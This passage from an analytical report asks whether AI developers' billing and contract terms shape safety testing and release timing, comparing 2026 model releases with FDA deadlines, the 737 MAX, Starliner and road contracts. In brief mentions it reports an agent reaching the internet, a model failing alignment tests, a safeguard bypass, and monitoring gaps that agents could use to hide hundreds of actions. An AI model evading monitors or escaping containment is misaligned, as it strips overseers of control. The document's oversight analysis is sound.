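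The cost of the stop depended on the contract. A customer paying by the token owed nothing for a model it couldn't use. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8, so a company that would have spent $12,000 on Fable 5 in those weeks could have sent the same work to Opus 4.8 for $6,000. Anthropic would have lost the other $6,000, or all $12,000 if the company went to a rival, minus what it could earn from the idle chips. The company would have saved money by switching to Opus 4.8, but it would have had to use a weaker model and perhaps rewrite its software.

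Subscribers had already paid a flat fee, which Anthropic had promised would include two weeks of Fable 5 before they needed to buy usage credits. They had three days of access before the order. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the model came back, Anthropic offered seven more days at half the usual weekly limit. With the first three days, this equalled six and a half days of full use instead of fourteen. After complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July. Some customers asked for their money back, and Anthropic offered refunds in proportion to the time left. It kept the whole fee from everyone who stayed and saved the cost of running its most expensive public model.

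Despite the stop, customers could spend prepaid credits on other Claude models. A customer with a committed-spend contract, however, could fall short of its commitment. If it switched $1 million of planned Fable 5 use to Opus 4.8, it would spend only $500,000 of its commitment and have to find another use for the rest. Whether Anthropic excused such shortfalls isn't public.

Few buyers had probably reserved capacity for a model that had been on sale for three days. If a model were stopped later, a buyer under Google's and Microsoft's ordinary terms would have to keep paying for its reserved capacity and find another model to use it on.

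No payment term covered the legal work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that customers as well as developers might need ways to check the nationality of a model's users.

The episode fits the argument that a developer loses revenue sooner under metering than under flat fees when it withdraws a model. It doesn't show that a developer would resist a withdrawal more under one than the other, because Anthropic had no choice.

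### The cases side by side

None of the accounts of these cases attributes the decision to the way customers were paying.

| Date | Decision | State of testing | Stated reason | How customers paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Catastrophic-risk tests reportedly took one week | OpenAI denied cutting corners | Free use, subscriptions, tokens |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google said it had tested; report came weeks later | Release was experimental | Free use, subscriptions, later tokens |
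| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | Some testers reportedly had only days | Testing had become more efficient | Subscriptions, tokens |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | Tested, but under a looser policy than in 2023 | Old policy was outdated | Subscriptions, tokens |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones its open model | More tests planned | No way to recall it | Free download |
| March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Pro | No system card of its own | None given for this model | Subscriptions, tokens |
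| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Tests had shown strong cyber abilities | Too dangerous for wide release | Free credits, then tokens |
| June 2026 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Outsiders found a bypass after release | Government order | Subscriptions, tokens |
| August 2026 (announced) | OpenAI pauses some training | Models still in training | Break-in and cyber risk | Not yet on sale |
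| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Required tests done; monitoring research continued | Safeguards judged sufficient | Subscriptions, tokens |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Evaluations also stopped | Agent reached the internet | Not yet on sale |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Did badly on alignment tests | Below the company's standard | Planned for ChatGPT and Codex |
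| October 2026 (disclosed) | Anthropic delays training a model | Before training | Protection against theft | Not yet on sale |

The table can't separate the effect of one payment structure from another, because nearly every model that went on general sale served both subscribers and token customers, whether its developer had rushed it or tested it at length. The two exceptions, the open model and Mythos Preview, brought in little or no revenue at first, and their developers held both back. But these are only two cases, and the danger of each model explains its developer's caution at least as well as the lack of revenue does.

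The companies' records over time don't support the claim that metering encourages early release. OpenAI faced its worst complaints about rushed tests when most of its revenue came from subscriptions, and it announced its longest delays after moving some customers to per-token billing. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in the same month that it moved enterprise customers to usage-based billing. This is evidence against a strong effect of metering on release dates, but the models had also become far more dangerous by 2026, which could easily hide a moderate effect.

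### What else could explain the dates

Competitors' launches explain several of the dates better. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference. By September 2026 it had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and it gave GPT-6 Astra the same token prices as Fable 5. When OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025, it didn't rule out releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*.

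Both companies also wanted to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering in early June, days before it released Fable 5, and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a week before the date then reported for its listing. These dates are consistent with Anthropic hurrying, since a strong new model helps to sell shares, or with it taking extra care, since a second recall that month would have been disastrous.

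Politics may have encouraged the delays. TechSpot (2026) asked how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI never said when the pause began, so outsiders can't tell whether it came before or after the threat. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before President Trump was due to meet the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI's. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not recently broken into Hugging Face, which probably explains the contrast better than its customers' contracts do.

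The evidence is lopsided because most reports of rushed testing came from employees or testers unhappy enough to talk to journalists, while most reports of delays came from companies that wanted credit for them. Models that went on sale after ordinary testing didn't make the news, and a developer that quietly skipped a test had reason to keep the payment terms quiet too. Outsiders have begun to check some of the companies' accounts. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

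## What payment terms did to safety testing in other industries

US drug regulators approve medicines in bursts just before their deadlines, and researchers have debated since 2008 whether those medicines are less safe than others. Researchers have records of hundreds of drugs to study, whereas frontier AI developers have made far fewer major releases. In other cases, involving aircraft, spacecraft and roads, money also depended on a date or a safety decision.

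### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress set deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. Drug companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers, and in return the agency aimed to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs and 12 months for most others, a limit Congress cut to 10 months in 1997. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that missing them could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff.

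Once a deadline has passed, the FDA has much less reason to hurry, because the drug can no longer count towards its target. Approvals should therefore pile up before the deadline and drop off after it. Carpenter and colleagues found this pattern among 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month its chances had fallen nearly twelvefold. The sixth month had no such peak before 1992, and when Congress shortened the standard deadline from 12 months to 10, the peak for standard drugs moved with it. These changes are hard to explain unless the deadlines caused the peaks.

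The effect on safety is much less certain. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and reported that the first group later had more safety problems. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, denied that the deadlines affected safety. Carpenter later admitted to mistakes in the data but stood by the conclusion. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other would noticeably change the result.

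Three later analyses disagree with one another. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reworked the 2012 study and objected that it contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his own agency, but he also knew its records well. He, Schick and three others then examined an internal FDA database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). Downing, Shah and colleagues followed new drugs for a median of almost 12 years in a separate 2017 study, which katheride summarised for a medical college library in *Hot Topics*.

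| Study | Drugs | Approvals close to the deadline, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved from 1993 to 2007 | Odds of a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) 3.3 times as high; odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high |
| Schick and colleagues, comment on the 2012 study | A corrected set | No robust or statistically significant difference |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched by the end of 2009 | No link with boxed warnings or withdrawals |
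| Downing and colleagues, in katheride | 222, approved from 2001 to 2010 | 1.9 times the rate of withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety notices combined |

Withdrawals are too rare to settle the matter. The standard error in the 2012 study implies that the true ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. The FDA database included only 11 withdrawals, so Schick and Miller's team could easily have missed a real effect. Downing's team had 123 safety events, though nearly half were only notices. Their estimate also has a wide range, from 1.2 to 3.1. It's probably still the best of the four, and it suggests a smaller effect than the 2012 study.

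Downing's team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events. Easy cases may take less time to review, but the result is still evidence against the idea that fast reviews are bad. If the deadlines did harm, they probably did it by cutting short reviews that needed longer.

The last steps of a review seem to have suffered most. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about safe doses and known dangers. Carpenter and colleagues also found that outside advisory committees examined a smaller share of drugs once the FDA had deadlines. The researchers didn't test whether either change caused the later safety problems, but the pattern fits the theory that a team behind schedule for a milestone payment cuts the last steps of its work.

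A date can cause a rush even when nobody loses money by missing it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia together made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals before the Lunar New Year. Cohen, Gurun and Li knew of no regulator with a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's financial year ends in September.

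Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was only marginally significant in the American data, and clearer in the European data. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December's drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to get a lax review. They suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a break. If so, part of the apparent effect of the FDA's fees may come from having any deadline at all.

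The fee system resembles a milestone payment, because money depends on finishing by a date. But an AI developer has more to gain from cutting a review short than an FDA reviewer does, because the developer judges its own model and earns money as soon as customers can use it. The FDA reviewer judges another organisation's product and earns nothing from its sales.

Faults also come to light at different speeds in drugs and AI models. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. Most frontier models are obsolete long before that, and users may find a serious fault within days, as they did with the update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. A developer can also withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. A rushed model test may therefore do less lasting damage than a rushed drug review, unless the fault allows irreversible harm before the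 model is withdrawn.

### A discount if pilots needed a simulator

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for its new 737 MAX. The contract required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, according to the congressional inquiry, as quoted by AirInsight. CBS News put the possible cost at up to $400 million, which implies about 400 aircraft.

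Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. In October 2018 and March 2019, a failed sensor triggered it wrongly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the final report of the committee's inquiry, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

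The investigators found that Boeing had tried not to present MCAS as a new function, because doing so risked more scrutiny and a simulator requirement. Hours after the FAA approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked to remove all mention of it from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. As a result, pilots didn't know the system existed. In 2016 a Boeing engineer who saw a pilot struggling in a simulator asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and another employee questioned its reliance on a single sensor. According to CBS News, the investigators concluded that Boeing had dismissed such questions or not looked into them thoroughly.

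It's harder to say how much the Southwest contract added to Boeing's other motives. Boeing was selling the MAX to airlines everywhere as an aircraft their pilots could fly with little retraining, so it would have wanted to avoid a simulator requirement even without the discount. It was also competing with the Airbus A320neo. The committee's summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, blames that competition for efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. The full report says the crashes had no single cause and also blames faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA.

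The discount was a poor reason to take a large risk. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, 50 times the $400 million it could have owed Southwest at most. If that $400 million had been Boeing's only concern, avoiding the training would have lost money on average if it raised the chance of such a disaster by more than two percentage points. Boeing's managers probably never made that calculation, because they assumed pilots would react quickly enough to a fault in MCAS.

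The Southwest term tied money to a regulator's decision rather than to a deadline, and Boeing could influence that decision through what it disclosed. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a contract that cut the developer's fee if a safety evaluation led to tighter restrictions on the model. No published agreement for a frontier model seems to include such a term, but outcome-based pricing could have a similar effect, since a seller earns nothing from a task that the model refuses. A developer would then have a reason to describe a new ability as a small extension of an old one to avoid new tests.

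The comparison is weaker on regulation. Boeing needed the FAA's approval, so it could gain by withholding information from the FAA. A US AI developer mostly decides for itself whether its tests are sufficient, so there are fewer people it would need to mislead or who could stop it. The MAX had been in service for 17 months before the first crash, and Boeing then took far longer to repair and recertify it than Anthropic took to build a new filter for Fable 5.

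### Two spacecraft under one form of contract

NASA used fixed-price contracts to replace the Space Shuttle. In September 2014 it awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to develop capsules and carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA pays each company as it completes agreed milestones. A company that runs an extra test has to pay for it and may also wait longer for its next payment, whereas under NASA's older cost-plus contracts the government reimbursed the cost of the test.

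Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew in December 2019. The capsule had taken the wrong time from its rocket, so its clock was about 11 hours off. The capsule fired its thrusters as though it were at a later stage of the flight, and used so much fuel that it couldn't reach the International Space Station. While it was in orbit, engineers found a second software error that could have made the discarded service module hit the capsule, and they fixed it a few hours before landing.

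Better tests would have caught the first error before launch. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said in February 2020 that his team had tested the flight in segments rather than from start to finish. They had stopped a joint test with the rocket's software when the capsule separated, just before the wrong clock would have caused trouble. A full run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Boeing set aside $410 million for a second uncrewed flight.

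This looks like what theory predicts for a fixed-price contract, but Mulholland denied that Boeing had cut the tests to save money. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but a team can also split up a long test because short ones are easier to run and repeat. NASA accepted some blame, and one of its managers said the agency had watched SpaceX's software more closely because SpaceX's methods were less familiar. The joint review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations, many about testing.

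SpaceX did much better with the same kind of contract and less money. Its Crew Dragon docked with the station without a crew in March 2019. The next month, the capsule exploded during a ground test of its escape engines, with nobody aboard. The explosion was expensive, but the test exposed the fault before the spacecraft carried astronauts. SpaceX redesigned the part responsible, tested the escape system in flight in January 2020 and carried two astronauts to the station that May. Starliner didn't carry astronauts until June 2024, when it had thruster failures and helium leaks, and NASA brought the capsule home empty.

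The contract's form therefore can't explain the difference between the two companies. SpaceX had been flying a cargo version of its capsule to the station since 2012, which gave it years of practice that Boeing lacked. Fixed-price milestones may still have hurt Boeing more, because a company that is behind and losing money has more reason to save on tests, but two companies are too few to tell.

NASA's contracts had the same general form as the Pentagon's fixed-amount prototype agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but much more money depended on them. NASA was also the main customer for both capsules, employed engineers who could check the work, and could refuse to put astronauts aboard. No single buyer has that much power over a frontier model, and if the Pentagon rejected a prototype, the developer could still sell the underlying model to other customers. Because NASA's price was fixed,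 Boeing also had to pay for a second test flight after the first one failed, whereas an AI developer whose model fails a buyer's test usually loses only the sale.

### Paying road builders by the day

Highway departments often want builders to hurry, because drivers lose time while a road is under repair. California's transport department has awarded some contracts by "A+B" bidding, in which each builder offers a price (A) and a number of days (B). The department assigns a dollar value to each day, adds the value of the days to the price, and picks the lowest total. Suppose one builder bids $10 million and 100 days, and another bids $10.5 million and 60 days. If a day is worth $20,000, the totals are $12 million and $11.7 million, so the faster builder wins despite the higher price. A builder that finishes late pays for each extra day.

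Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared A+B contracts with otherwise similar ones that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. Builders finished the A+B jobs 30% to 40% faster, and the time saved was worth more to commuters than the increase in cost. They estimated that switching every ordinary contract to an efficient A+B design would have produced a net gain of $1.14 billion, nearly 22% of the contracts' total value. In an earlier version (Bajari and Lewis 2009), they estimated gains of $1.52 billion from the best policy and $359 million from the contracts California actually used. The dollar estimates depend on how they modelled the builders' bids, but the increase in speed comes from a direct comparison.

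These estimates compare commuters' time with builders' costs, but they don't cover whether roads built faster cracked sooner or whether more workers got hurt. Builders can finish sooner without reducing quality by adding night shifts and machines, but they can also give materials less time to set, which might reduce it. State inspectors can check the finished road against a specification, so a builder who lowers quality to save time risks having to redo the work.

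A daily charge for lateness resembles the developer's cost of delay under metered pricing. The road contracts show that such a charge can speed up work a great deal, and suggest that the extra speed needn't come from skipping tests. The developer in the earlier example, which loses $7 million for each day of delay, could afford to hire more testers and run more evaluations in parallel.

The comparison with road building fails mainly because an AI developer largely decides for itself what counts as finished, while a road builder is paid for finishing work that someone else has specified and will inspect. Some tests also take a long time regardless of funding, as GPT-4's testers reportedly found.

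### Fixed dates and daily losses

Both kinds of incentive change how fast people work. The FDA's approvals bunched before its deadlines, and California's road builders finished sooner when each day cost them money. But only the drug studies measured what happened to safety afterwards, and their results conflict. None of these cases strictly involves payment for use. The road builders didn't earn more when more cars used the road, and Boeing's discount didn't depend on how often Southwest flew.

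There is better evidence that lump sums at fixed dates harm testing than that continuous payments do, partly because dates are easier to study. With a deadline, researchers can compare work finished just before it with work finished at other times. A steady daily loss affects all the work equally, so they have to find similar projects without the incentive, as Lewis and Bajari did. They would struggle to find any for frontier models, because developers sell nearly every model by the token. Metered pricing could do as much harm as a deadline and be harder to detect, because the harm wouldn't peak around a particular date.

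Even a deadline effect would be hard to detect in AI. Suppose serious faults later appeared in 15% of models released just before a deadline and 5% of the others, the rates in Carpenter's corrected drug figures. Researchers would need about 280 releases, half of them close to a deadline, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to know the deadlines, many of which are in private contracts.

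The drug studies are probably more relevant to AI buyers than to developers. FDA reviewers, like Pentagon testers, have limited time to check a product that another organisation has made. The Pentagon's 30-day criterion is therefore the closest match to the FDA's deadlines, although it gives testers about a tenth of the time the FDA allows for a standard drug. If the same pattern held, the Pentagon would approve many models in the last few days of the period, and the last checks would be the most likely to suffer. Officials could look for this in their own records by comparing when each model entered use with when each test ended.
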